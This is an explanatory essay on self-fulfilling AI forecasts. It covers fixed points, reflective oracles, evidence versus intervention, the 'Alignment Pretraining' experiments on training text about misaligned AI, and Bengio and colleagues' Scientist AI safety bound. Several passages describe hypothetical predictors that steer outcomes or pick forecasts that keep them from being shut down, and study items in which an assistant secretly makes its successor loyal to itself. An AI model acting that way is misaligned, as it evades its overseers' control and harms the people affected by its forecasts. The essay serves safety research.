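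The paper uses a relative of Brouwer's theorem to prove that some oracle meets these conditions for all such questions at once. This is the theory behind interstice's claim that the predictor in the AI laboratory has a fixed point to find. However, the proof doesn't determine which answers the oracle gives. If we change the program so that it outputs 1 after "yes" and 0 after "no", the oracle can always answer "yes", always answer "no", or give each answer half the time. All three satisfy the definition, just as three forecasts come true for the bank. Similarly, Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players in a game who rely on a reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is an oracle that makes them play it.

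*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) builds on these oracles to construct strategies that a computer can approximate. The approximations eventually converge on the right answer, but there may never be a way to tell that they have. A working predictor needs a way to model itself that takes less computation.

### A predictor that does not recognize itself

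Maxwell expected an ordinary predictor to treat data about itself like any other data. In 2019 he called such a predictor a "dualist", after the philosophical view that separates the mind from the physical world. Its model of the world may contain a machine that makes forecasts, but nothing in the model identifies that machine as the predictor itself. Maxwell argued that it wouldn't look for a fixed point, because knowing its forecast before making it would take time travel. He offered $100 for a clear account of how such a predictor could go wrong.

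Demski replied that a predictor can predict a good deal about its next answer without time travel. If it has answered many similar questions, it can often predict what its answer will be, though not if its answers change too quickly. It may also predict that people and the machine will gradually settle into a pattern, as with the man who does whatever the machine predicts. It may then "jump ahead" to the end of the process, so some of the movement towards a fixed point happens inside its own computation.

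Another commenter, evhub, doubted that training would produce a dualist. A dualist predictor that has to model itself would store its forecasting method twice, once in the machinery that makes forecasts and once in its model of the world. Training favours simple models, so evhub expected the predictor to use the same machinery for both and so identify itself with the machine in its model. Maxwell answered that having a brain doesn't teach people neuroscience. They learn it by observation, and he expected a predictor to learn about itself the same way. The two didn't reach agreement.

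Maxwell's disagreement with Lukas Finnveden turned out to be about how the predictor is trained. Finnveden accepted that a predictor trained on fixed data and then frozen would probably behave like a dualist. He was imagining one that developers grade on live outcomes and adjust by trial and error. This training would favour predictors that look for fixed points, because their forecasts come true.

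The prize went to a commenter called Bunthut, who argued that even a crude description of the machine is enough to cause trouble. Suppose the predictor believes that the box on the desk always makes whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paper clips. Its owner asks how likely his digital records are to last a century. The answer will affect how carefully he protects them, so the predictor has to work out what the box will say. It concludes that the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling probability, because an owner who distrusts his digital records will buy more paper and paper clips. That number will be correct once announced, so the predictor announces it. The predictor has no desire for paper clips, but it ends up choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts by the rule it believes the box follows.

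In November 2019 Maxwell conceded that the predictor only has to believe that the machine's forecasts come true. Suppose the predictor works by writing a story about the future and revising whatever is implausible. In the first draft, the machine gives the bank a 0.60 chance of failing, which would make the true chance 0.76. This doesn't fit the machine's record, so the predictor changes the machine's forecast to 0.76. The true chance then becomes 0.95, and a further revision produces a consistent story in which the machine forecasts 0.95. If the machine in the story is the predictor itself, the predictor has found a fixed point without recognizing itself.

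The machine could also be a different predictor on the same table. Two predictors that know nothing about themselves could lead each other to a fixed point if each learned what the other had forecast. Maxwell wasn't certain that the revisions would always work, because making the forecast fit the outcome can make another part of the story less plausible. But a consistent story is among the most plausible ones, so a good search will tend to find one. A predictor may therefore make self-fulfilling forecasts even without the self-model that Velleman's diner has.

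### One's own answer as evidence

A predictor that takes account of its own answers can draw the wrong conclusions from them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model then has to choose a box without this knowledge, so it picks one at random. If it treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, it becomes certain that it will win.

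Let θ be the box that holds the prize and a the box that the model opens. Treating the choice as evidence gives

P(prize | a) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ | a) = 1,

with the sum running over both possible values of θ. Treating it as an intervention gives

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, a) × P(θ) = 1/2.

The "do" marks an action that came from outside the process that produced the records. Opening a box still affects what the model finds, but it is no longer evidence of where the prize was beforehand. Bengio and colleagues use the same operator in their design for a safe predictor.

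The same mistake can give a forecaster false fixed points. Suppose half of all banks are weak and half are strong. For years, an analyst who could inspect their accounts announced a 0.90 chance of failure for weak banks and 0.10 for strong ones, and she was right. Because depositors listened to her, a strong bank's chance of failing would have risen to 0.30 if she had announced 0.90, and a weak bank's would have fallen to 0.70 if she had announced 0.10. Now a predictor that can't see the accounts replaces her.

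| Announcement | Chance of failure if it counts as evidence | Chance of failure if it counts as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | (0.90 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | (0.70 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.40 |

If the predictor treats its announcements as evidence, it will find two seemingly self-fulfilling forecasts to choose from, although neither would come true if announced. The reaction function f describes what an announcement causes, so the predictor needs the last column to find actual fixed points.

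Ortega and colleagues also tried both treatments on a model that imitates an expert choosing among five slot machines. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time, and the model doesn't know which machine is best. In three sample runs of 20 rounds, the model that treated its past choices as evidence tended to repeat them, and it settled on a wrong machine in two of the runs. The model that treated them as interventions ended up mostly choosing the best machine in all three.

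The paper shows how to train a model to make this distinction. The model chooses an action, an expert then reveals what she would have done, and the score depends on the probability the model assigned to her choice. A stop-gradient blocks gradients through the model's own action. But this method requires an expert who can respond to whatever the model does. Ortega and colleagues left open how to get the same result from archived data, which is what most developers of forecasters have.

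### Copies that agree without communicating

Suppose a hundred copies of one predictor each publish a forecast for the original bank, and depositors respond to the average. No single copy has much influence. If 99 copies announce 0.20 and one announces 0.95, the average is 0.2075 and the bank's chance of failing stays at 0.20. But together the copies determine the bank's chance of failing, because either 0.20 or 0.95 comes true if they all announce it.

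The copies can be accurate only if they agree. If each copy tossed its own coin to choose between 0.20 and 0.95, the average forecast would be about 0.575, the bank's chance of failing would be about 0.72, and every copy would be wrong. Copies that run the same program on the same information, with no separate source of randomness, all give the same forecast. Whatever makes one of them choose 0.95 makes the others choose it too, even if it is only a rule for picking the largest number.

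Fallenstein and colleagues' oracle provides a more general way to coordinate. Each player asks the same oracle which action is best, given what the others will do, and the answers form an equilibrium. The players don't need to exchange messages, because the oracle determines which equilibrium they play. Their actions can still fail to match if that equilibrium involves randomizing, because the oracle's random answers to different players are independent.

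A copy could also reason that the others work the same way, so its own answer is evidence of theirs even though it doesn't cause them. If the copy instead saw its answer purely as an intervention, it would treat the other 99 answers as fixed and conclude that it could barely affect the bank. Decision theorists disagree about which approach is rational when the others really are copies.

The difference matters under outcome scoring. The small traders in Treutlein and Hudson's market do best by being accurate. But if a hundred copies of a predictor each maximized the log score and considered their answers linked, they would all announce 0.95, as a single dominant forecaster would. Splitting a predictor's influence among many copies is therefore not enough to remove the incentive to steer the outcome.

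### What models read about AI

A language model can also learn from its training text how systems like itself are supposed to behave. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout, argued in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025) that this could make fears about AI come true. If developers train a powerful model to predict a blog post that says powerful models will probably have bad goals, the model may become more likely to adopt them. Turner called for experiments to measure the effect and compare ways of preventing it. According to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he said the problem was still "pretty hypothetical".

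Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, along with stories about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The other two learned from the ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

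The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, and a prompt told the model that it was an AI assistant. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the assistant's own. Articles and similar sources supplied 2,671 of the scenarios, and the artificial documents covered situations like these. The other 1,503 came from textbooks, and the experimenters wrote no documents for them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

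| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The textbook questions are the better test, because the model hadn't read stories written to match them. The good examples reduced misaligned choices on these questions by 34 percentage points, but the bad examples had no effect. The filtered model's result best supports Turner's worry, since it suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes models choose worse. However, the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion as well as gloomy predictions, so we can't tell which of these made the difference.

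Tice and colleagues then trained all four models in the same way to be assistants. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had read good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the article questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Even the model that had read bad examples did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. Some other ways of adding the bad examples did cause a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

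The models were small and answered two-choice questions, and the experimenters couldn't afford to repeat the training runs to measure random variation. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Alignment Pretraining* also warned against relying on filtering the training data. A model trained on data that never mentions cheating on training tasks may cheat less at first, but if it finds a way to cheat anyway, it will lack the context to identify this as wrong.

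This loop through training data differs from a choice among fixed points, which a predictor makes while answering a question. The models of Tice and colleagues could not influence the stories they were trained on, which other systems had written at the experimenters' direction. A model's behaviour affects the training text only if it reaches a later model's data, through people's reports or the model's own writing. Each generation of models is then one round of repeated retraining. Ortega and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a model's own writing fills the next dataset and retraining only confirms its delusions.

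Let r be the share of stories about AI in which the AI behaves badly, and let g(r) be how often a model trained on those stories behaves badly. If later stories reported the models' behaviour accurately, the process could settle wherever g(r) = r. It could have both a good and a bad stable point only if g rose faster than r somewhere between them. The experiments don't show whether it does, because nobody measured r in the ordinary text or trained a new model on reports about the old one.

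The training text could still act as a tie-break rule when a model answers a question. Suppose a government asks a model whether a rival's AI systems will honour an agreement. A reassuring answer would lead to cooperation and a gloomy one to a breakdown, so either answer would come true. The stories about AI that the model learned from may determine which answer it gives.

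## Reach, credibility and superhuman skill

A tie-break rule matters only if several forecasts would come true. The bank has three self-consistent forecasts partly because we have assumed so far that every depositor who matters reads the forecast and acts on it. In practice, many depositors would never see it, and others would ignore it.

Let r be the forecast's reach, the share of depositors who see it and act on it. Assume that the rest behave as if nobody had published anything, which on its own would give the bank a 0.20 chance of failing, and that each group counts in proportion to its size. The reaction function is then

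g(p) = (1 − r) × 0.20 + r × f(p).

### How many readers a crisis needs

A forecast of 0.20 is correct at any reach r, but a forecast of a crisis can be correct only if enough people read it. An announcement can raise the chance of failure to at most 0.20 + 0.75r, and only a forecast of 0.7 or more raises it that far. Such a forecast can be correct only if 0.20 + 0.75r is at least 0.7, so r must be at least 2/3. With less reach, the graph of g is below the diagonal for every forecast above 0.20, and 0.20 is the only self-consistent forecast.

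At a reach of exactly 2/3, a second self-consistent forecast appears at 0.70. With more reach, it splits into a stable crisis forecast and an unstable one below it. The third column of the table shows how much of the range from 0 to 1 lies in the crisis basin. The last column shows the forecast a predictor announces if it maximizes its log score.

| Reach | Self-consistent forecasts | Size of the crisis basin | Best-scoring announcement |
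|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.20 | None | 0.20 |
| 0.70 | 0.20, 0.62, 0.725 | 38% | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 | 50% | 0.20 or 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.20, 0.445, 0.875 | 55% | 0.875 |
| 1.00 | 0.20, 0.414, 0.95 | 59% | 0.95 |

At a reach of 0.8, the outer two forecasts score equally, because an event with a 0.80 chance is as uncertain as one with a 0.20 chance. Above 0.8, the crisis is the more certain outcome, so the predictor switches to forecasting it. If the predictor's reach grows from 0.795 to 0.805, the bank's chance of failing jumps from 0.20 to just over 0.80.

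Stop-gradient training does not produce this switch. A predictor that settled on a forecast of 0.20 when it had few readers keeps that forecast as its audience grows, because 0.20 remains stable.

Reach depends on credibility as well as readership. If 90% of depositors read the forecast and 70% of those readers act on it, r is 0.63 and 0.20 is the only forecast that comes true. If the predictor's reputation improves and 90% of readers act on the forecast, r rises to 0.81. A predictor that maximizes its log score would then announce a crisis, even though it has no more information about banks than before.

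The formula probably understates the danger in one respect, because depositors who never read the forecast may still join a queue they see outside a branch. The forecast's readers can therefore have more influence than their numbers suggest.

### What makes a reaction steep

The slope of the reaction function is proportional to reach, r, and for this bank is at most 1.875r. Below a reach of about 0.53, the slope is less than 1 everywhere, which guarantees a single fixed point. Between 0.53 and 2/3, the slope exceeds 1 in places, but the graph still meets the diagonal only once. A slope above 1 therefore allows several fixed points but doesn't guarantee them.

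Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a more general condition for machine learning. Repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point if

ε < γ / β,

where ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model, γ measures how sharply the loss curves as the model changes, and β measures how strongly the loss's gradient responds to changes in the data. For a single probability and squared error, γ and β are both 2 and ε is the steepest slope of the reaction function, so the condition is again a slope below 1.

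A forecast needs less reach to fulfill itself when the people who trust it all act at the same threshold. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that reactions often jump in practice because decision makers act when a prediction crosses a threshold. If every depositor who trusted the forecast withdrew at exactly 0.5, a crisis forecast would come true once 0.20 + 0.75r was at least 0.5, which requires a reach of only 0.4.

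A forecaster can have power even when there is only one fixed point. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define "performative power" as the largest average change that a platform could cause among its participants by changing its predictions. For the bank, the equivalent is 0.75r. At a reach of 0.6, an honest forecaster could announce only 0.20, but someone willing to publish a false forecast of 0.95 could raise the chance of failure from 0.20 to 0.65. As the credit union example showed, a predictor scored on outcomes may prefer an inaccurate forecast when only one forecast is accurate.

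### Four meanings of "superhuman"

*Predictors as Agents* attributes its most extreme case, the adversarial speech, to a "VERY superhuman" predictor. "Superhuman" could refer to at least four abilities, which affect the choice of forecast differently.

A predictor might know the reaction function better than any person does. This would help it work out in advance which forecasts will come true, but it would not create new self-fulfilling forecasts, because the reaction function is a fact about the audience. A predictor can also reach a fixed point without this knowledge, through repeated retraining.

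The public might also trust the predictor more than it trusts any person. Trust changes the reaction function and can create a second and third fixed point where there was only one. But this trust needn't reflect skill, since a newspaper columnist whom every depositor believed would have the same effect.

Longer answers have more fixed points, for two reasons. First, they can cover more events. Each bank like the original one has three self-consistent forecasts, so a joint forecast for ten unconnected banks has 3^10 = 59,049. Second, they can include words that change how people react to the number. Suppose the reach is 0.5, so that 0.20 is the only accurate forecast when the predictor publishes just a number. Now suppose the predictor can add an explanation, and an alarming enough one makes its readers withdraw their money whatever the number is. With such an explanation, the chance of failure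 is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.575. The predictor can therefore be accurate by announcing 0.20 with a calm explanation or 0.575 with an alarming one. A slope below 1 no longer guarantees a single accurate answer, and scoring only the number does not determine which explanation the predictor should give.

Finally, a predictor might be better at searching this set. If it picks one of the 59,049 versions at random, about five of the ten banks fail on average, and it almost never picks the version that gives every bank a 0.95 chance of failing. A search for the best log score picks that version every time. This search is easy because the predictor can consider each bank separately. If the banks' failures affected one another, it would have to compare combined outcomes for all ten.

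The third premise, that rich settings have many fixed points, requires either a trusting audience or rich answers. The seventh is that the choice is dangerous at superhuman skill, but how much skill is needed depends on the danger. A predictor with enough reach can push a bank into failure through an unlucky tie-break, without superhuman skill. Finding something like the adversarial speech takes rich answers and a powerful search informed by good knowledge of how people would react. Such an answer must also exist, and even a very large set of fixed points may contain nothing extreme. All 59,049 forecasts for the banks, for example, are combinations of ordinary successes and failures.

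### Forecasts that nobody has tried

A predictor can learn little from its own records about the effects of forecasts it has never made. If it has announced a 0.20 probability of failure for each of a thousand banks and about 200 have failed, depositors may be following the original reaction function or ignoring the forecasts altogether.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove a general version of this. They want to learn

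M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the average outcome for a case with features x if someone announces the prediction ŷ. A deterministic predictor always makes the same prediction for the same features, so the data can't separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features. A model that ignores ŷ completely fits just as well as the true one.

They identify three situations in which the effect can be learned if the predictions were recorded. In the first, the predictions include some randomness. In the second, they take only a few values, so very similar cases sometimes receive different predictions. In the third, the prediction rule is much more complex than the relationship it is meant to capture. For the bank, randomizing would mean sometimes announcing 0.95 to see what happened, and each test would probably cause a bank to fail.

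A capable predictor could still reason from other evidence, such as the history of bank runs or the effects of other people's warnings. Such evidence would help more with familiar kinds of announcements than with a speech unlike anything people have heard.

Current systems may also handle questions of this kind poorly. "What would happen if I announced 0.95?" is a causal question, and ordinary forecasting records don't test causal reasoning directly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Its researchers are now testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one thing and compare the results.

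### Rivals, sceptics and hurricanes

Morgenstern recognized that a monopoly forecast would have more influence than one of several competing forecasts. If five forecasters each reached a fifth of the bank's depositors and only one predicted a crisis, the bank's chance of failing would rise to at most 0.35. In a simple economic model Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, two firms with perfectly interchangeable services are enough to reduce each firm's performative power to zero.

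AI forecasters have rivals. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows the forecasts of three companies, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, alongside those of experts and a forecasting community. But competition protects less if the rivals run on the same few language models, because they may all break a tie the same way, as the hundred copies did.

Some audiences are also hard to persuade. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that politicians rarely take forecasts seriously. Such scepticism keeps a forecast's reach low, but it may fade if the forecaster builds a good track record.

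For some events, reach doesn't matter. A forecast of a hurricane's path can't change the path, so its reaction function is flat even if everyone reads it. A forecast of the hurricane's death toll can change the toll, but a higher forecast makes more people evacuate, which lowers the toll. That reaction function slopes downward, like the one for the traffic jam, so it has at most one fixed point.

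### The evidence in 2026

Outside toy models, nobody has measured how predictors choose among fixed points. The available evidence separately covers whether forecasts change events, how persuasive and accurate AI systems are, and how many people use them.

Forecasts can influence the outcomes they predict. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues cite evidence that Zillow's house-price estimates affect sale prices, and that a bank's prediction of a borrower's creditworthiness affects her finances through the interest rate she pays. AI forecasters may be starting to have similar effects. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a cofounder of Mantic says its forecasts are "probably already having a small impact" because customers use them for trading. These cases show that some reaction functions aren't flat, but not that any is steep enough that either of two different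 forecasts would come true if it were made.

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In four experiments, 6,923 people discussed a political issue or a charity with either an AI system or a human persuader. On a 100-point scale, the AI systems shifted political attitudes 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had prepared and could win cash prizes. The AI systems were also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

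Much of this advantage came from the amount of information. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the experimenters limited AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had extra coaching disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. This suggests that the explanation attached to a forecast could matter more than the number in it, which makes the third sense of "superhuman" more important.

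The effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That decline would do little to protect a bank from a run, which can be over in days. But a predictor that publishes a number may have far less influence than these AI systems, which the experimenters had instructed to persuade people in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes.

AI systems have also become much better at forecasting. In February, Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, said that AI might overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. On September 5th, an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came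 second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

These results suggest rough equality with the best humans, and even that is disputed. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares current AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, found that no entrant with enough resolved questions had reliably beaten the market prices it was given. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) likens the tournament wins to "exhibition results". Entrants also have little influence over most of the events they forecast, so the results provide little evidence of what they would do if they had more.

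AI forecasters might soon reach a limit, because some events are inherently unpredictable. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues. It still gives about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best humans. Even at that limit, a predictor scored on outcomes would gain by making events more predictable.

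Hackenburg and colleagues report that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, but caution that persuasive skill "does not imply limitless reach". A chatbot with a large audience can still have little reach for a particular event. Suppose 60% of a bank's depositors use the same chatbot and a tenth of those ask it about the bank. Even if they all act on the answer, the reach is 0.06, and the chatbot can raise the bank's chance of failing only from 0.20 to 0.245.

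Conversely, a forecast with very few readers can have complete reach. If a lender sets its interest rates by a single model's predictions, that one reader determines what every borrower pays. A borrower who would repay at a low rate but default at a high one could then fulfill either a forecast of repayment or a forecast of default.

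## Whether dangerous goals follow

A lender's model can determine what thousands of borrowers pay without having any goals. Many people who worry about self-fulfilling forecasts are more afraid that a predictor will pursue its own goals, gather influence and resist being switched off. There are several good reasons to doubt that choosing among fixed points produces such a predictor.

### Picking without preferring

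A predictor facing several self-consistent forecasts has to announce one, but its choice may not reflect a preference. A commenter on *Predictors as Agents* argued this using the reflective oracles described earlier. Nothing in their definition favours the oracle with the best score. The commenter described a simple procedure for finding an oracle that fits the definition. It starts with any oracle, simulates about a million worlds in which programs consult it, moves it 1% of the way towards the answers that would have been right, and repeats these steps about 10,000 times. In the commenter's example, it ends at a stable oracle with a worse expected log score than the other stable one.

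interstice replied that the search for a fixed point would happen inside a model, and that training would favour searches that find high-scoring ones. The later retraction undercuts this reply, since ordinary training leaves a 70/30 mixture of self-fulfilling forecasts roughly as it is. Only selection among many versions of a model would restore the preference, as it did for the 20 forecasters. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* concludes that predictors without an incentive to influence outcomes would probably be safer than those that maximize their score, partly because nothing optimizes their choice of fixed point for a goal such as low entropy.

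But even if a predictor's choice among self-fulfilling forecasts expresses no preference, it still decides what happens. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives the example of a model that predicts a fall in the stock market, which makes people sell and so causes the fall. The paper argues that people's refusal to act on forecasts that lead to terrible outcomes would not rule out such outcomes, because the forecasts would then only have to look good to their readers. Even a forecast that looks bad can come true if acting on it is rational for each person. For example, a depositor who expects a bank run should withdraw her money, even if she would much prefer that there were no run.

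Arbitrary picks are also more dangerous when the same pick settles many questions. Suppose a predictor tosses a separate coin for each of a thousand banks like the original one, to choose between forecasts of 0.20 and 0.95. On average 575 banks fail, and the total is almost always between 525 and 625. If a single toss settles all the forecasts, the average is still 575, but either about 200 banks fail or about 950 do. An insurance fund that could cover 650 failures would almost certainly survive separate tosses but would go bankrupt half the time with a single toss. A program that applies one unexamined rule to similar questions behaves more like the single toss.

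### One question at a time

Even a predictor that chooses among self-fulfilling forecasts by a systematic rule may not be carrying out a plan. Many proposed predictors are stateless, meaning each answer depends only on the current question. A plan usually needs early steps that bring benefits later. A predictor that can't remember those steps, and gains nothing from their results, seems unable to carry out such a plan. Bengio and colleagues list statelessness as one protection against strategies that unfold over many questions.

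An example in their paper shows that this protection is limited. A number z goes up or down by one each round. The chance that it goes up equals the published forecast, but is kept between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is self-consistent. If a predictor always announces the largest self-consistent forecast, 3/4, then z rises by half a step per round on average and is about 500 higher after a thousand rounds. Every forecast is accurate, and the predictor doesn't need memory or planning.

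A stateless predictor can even steer z to a particular place, because the question can include z's current position. Suppose it announces 3/4 when z is below 10, 1/4 when it is above 10, and 1/2 at 10. This brings z to 10 from any starting point and keeps it nearby, much as a thermostat controls a room's temperature without remembering past temperatures.

A constant upward bias is still weaker than a plan, because it doesn't adapt to keep pushing the outcome up when the reaction to forecasts changes. If the reaction changed so that forecasts of a rise made a fall more likely, the only self-consistent forecast would be 1/2. A predictor following the largest-number rule would then announce 1/2, and the upward drift would stop.

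### Power and shutdown

The best-known reason to fear goal-directed AI is that an AI can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and isn't shut down. Bengio and colleagues cite several theoretical arguments that goal-directed optimization tends to produce self-preservation and power-seeking for this reason. But money, computers or another year of operation would not help a predictor follow a tie-break rule such as "announce the smallest number".

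Suppose a company's board will decide this month whether to shut down its predictor, and will read the predictor's forecast before deciding. Forecasts of a 0.10 and a 0.95 chance of shutdown would both be self-fulfilling. Under the smallest-number rule, the predictor announces 0.10 and probably stays in service. But if the board asks how likely the predictor is to stay in service, the same rule selects a 0.05 chance, and the board almost certainly shuts it down. Under the best-score rule, the predictor announces a 0.95 chance of shutdown and will probably be shut down, because that forecast has an expected log score of −0.20, compared with −0.33 for the 0.10 forecast.

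This can change if the predictor chooses between the two forecasts by its total score on all questions, including later ones. Suppose it will answer a thousand more questions if it stays in service, with an expected log score of −0.20 on each. Every answer lowers its total, so it still chooses the forecast that makes shutdown more likely. Now suppose the developers add one point for each question it answers. The scoring rule is still strictly proper, and the extra point wouldn't change its forecast on any question considered alone. But each future question now adds an expected 0.80 points. Announcing 0.10 has an expected total of about 721 points, compared with about 41 for announcing 0.95, so the predictor announces 0.10, which makes it more likely to stay in service.

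A drive to avoid shutdown or gain power requires three conditions. The predictor's choice must depend on effects beyond the current question, staying in service or gaining influence must improve those effects, and the predictor must model this well enough to use it. A bare tie-break rule meets none of these conditions. A predictor that maximizes its total score could meet all three, and so could a planner hidden inside a predictor, like the cluster of connections in Demski's story.

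### Training without a stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues give the fullest recent argument that a predictor can avoid dangerous goals. Their design, called Scientist AI, separates the predictor from a "Scaffold", the ordinary code that decides which answers to release. The predictor learns from a fixed set of records, and its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would reach by updating a fixed prior on those records. Most text is recorded as something somebody said. If an author writes that she wants to survive no matter what, the predictor treats this as evidence about her rather than as text to imitate.

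Training has to be consequence-invariant, so developers must not reward, penalize, rank or select a predictor for the actual, predicted or desired effects of deploying its answers. For example, they must not keep whichever saved version was most accurate after release, because its forecasts may have influenced the outcomes. The predictor is still allowed to learn to predict the effects of its answers. This rule applies within a single training run. A later run can include the observed results as ordinary records, so repeated retraining could return in a slower form, from one model to the next.

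The formal definition uses "shuffles" that rearrange possible futures but leave the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. Training must treat a predictor and its shuffled counterpart alike. In the example of the moving number, one shuffle swaps up and down. A predictor with this symmetry must treat 10 and −10 as mirror images, so it can't bring z to 10 from every starting point. According to the paper, it could still hold z at zero, which is its own mirror image. It could also announce 3/4 whenever z is positive and 1/4 whenever z is negative, which would carry z hundreds of steps away in a direction determined by z's first few random moves. The definition requires this symmetry only of the training process, because a trained predictor could break it through ordinary errors.

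The predictor also treats its published answer as an intervention, not as evidence about the bank's earlier condition. No training signal flows back through that answer.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

In the safety argument, the designers choose a harmful event, H. Before the Scaffold releases an answer, a "Guardrail" uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of H compared with withholding it. (The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so a rise from 1% to 2% adds about 0.70.) If the estimated rise reaches a set threshold, the Scaffold withholds the answer. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind the Guardrail, its answers together would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, as measured by the exact posterior rather than the predictor's own estimate.

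Now sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss, which is zero only for the exact posterior. The bound given earlier as C × R is, in the paper's notation,

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of any band that is made up of dangerous predictors before training. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share in any band, at any step.

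Within each band, the dangerous share starts at R_shell or less, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad, so it ends at C_bad × R_shell or less. The overall probability is a weighted average across the bands, so it can't exceed C_bad × R_shell either.

| Claim | Status in the paper |
|---|---|
| The bound holds if C_bad is finite | Proved |
| The exact posterior is unchanged by the shuffles | Proved |
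| R_shell is small | Supported by an informal argument |
| C_bad is small | Supported by an informal argument |
| The exact posterior's answers are safe behind the Guardrail | Assumed |
| The prior and the records are not slanted towards harm | Assumed |

The argument that R_shell is small concerns harms that require many coordinated errors. In one example, a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to miss 100 critical moments with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. The paper says that these numbers are only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the share in the example is this small only because the errors are treated as independent. If the same 1% of predictors made every error because of a general tendency to underestimate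 emotional harm, the share would be 1%.

The argument that C_bad is small rests on the earlier point that training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world. In practice, nobody can calculate C_bad or R_shell directly. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would disprove a claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find them would not prove it.

### Testing the bound on a choice of forecasts

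Bengio and colleagues do not apply their bound to a choice among fixed points. The new test below uses their definitions, but its conclusions are not theirs.

Suppose there are a thousand banks, each with a milder reaction than the original bank. Each bank's stable self-consistent forecasts of failure are 0.20 and 0.30, and its chance of failing is 0.20 if nobody publishes a forecast. Without forecasts, the probability that more than 250 of the banks fail (event H) is about 1 in 20,000.

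Suppose two predictors choose their own forecasts and know exactly how depositors will react, but one always announces 0.20 and the other always announces 0.30. About 300 banks fail under the second predictor, as it forecast, and the probability of H is above 99.9%. The Guardrail would probably not stop the second predictor, because no single forecast raises the log-odds of H by more than 0.04, even though the forecasts together raise them by about 18.

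The second predictor is dangerous even though it makes no errors. The informal argument for a small R_shell relies on counting coordinated departures from the posterior, so it doesn't apply to this predictor. If half of the error-free predictors broke ties this way, R_shell would be at least 1/2, and the bound would not be very reassuring.

### Moving the choice out of the predictor

Bengio and colleagues would answer that their predictor doesn't choose among self-fulfilling forecasts. The prior, the records and the question together determine a single posterior probability, which is the predictor's only target. The question of which forecast would come true arises only when the Scaffold decides what to publish, and the Scaffold must choose by explicit, audited criteria. The two imagined predictors would then be the same predictor with different Scaffolds.

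This is a good but incomplete answer to the worry about hidden goals. If an inspectable rule chooses among the forecasts, no tie is left for an undisclosed preference to settle.

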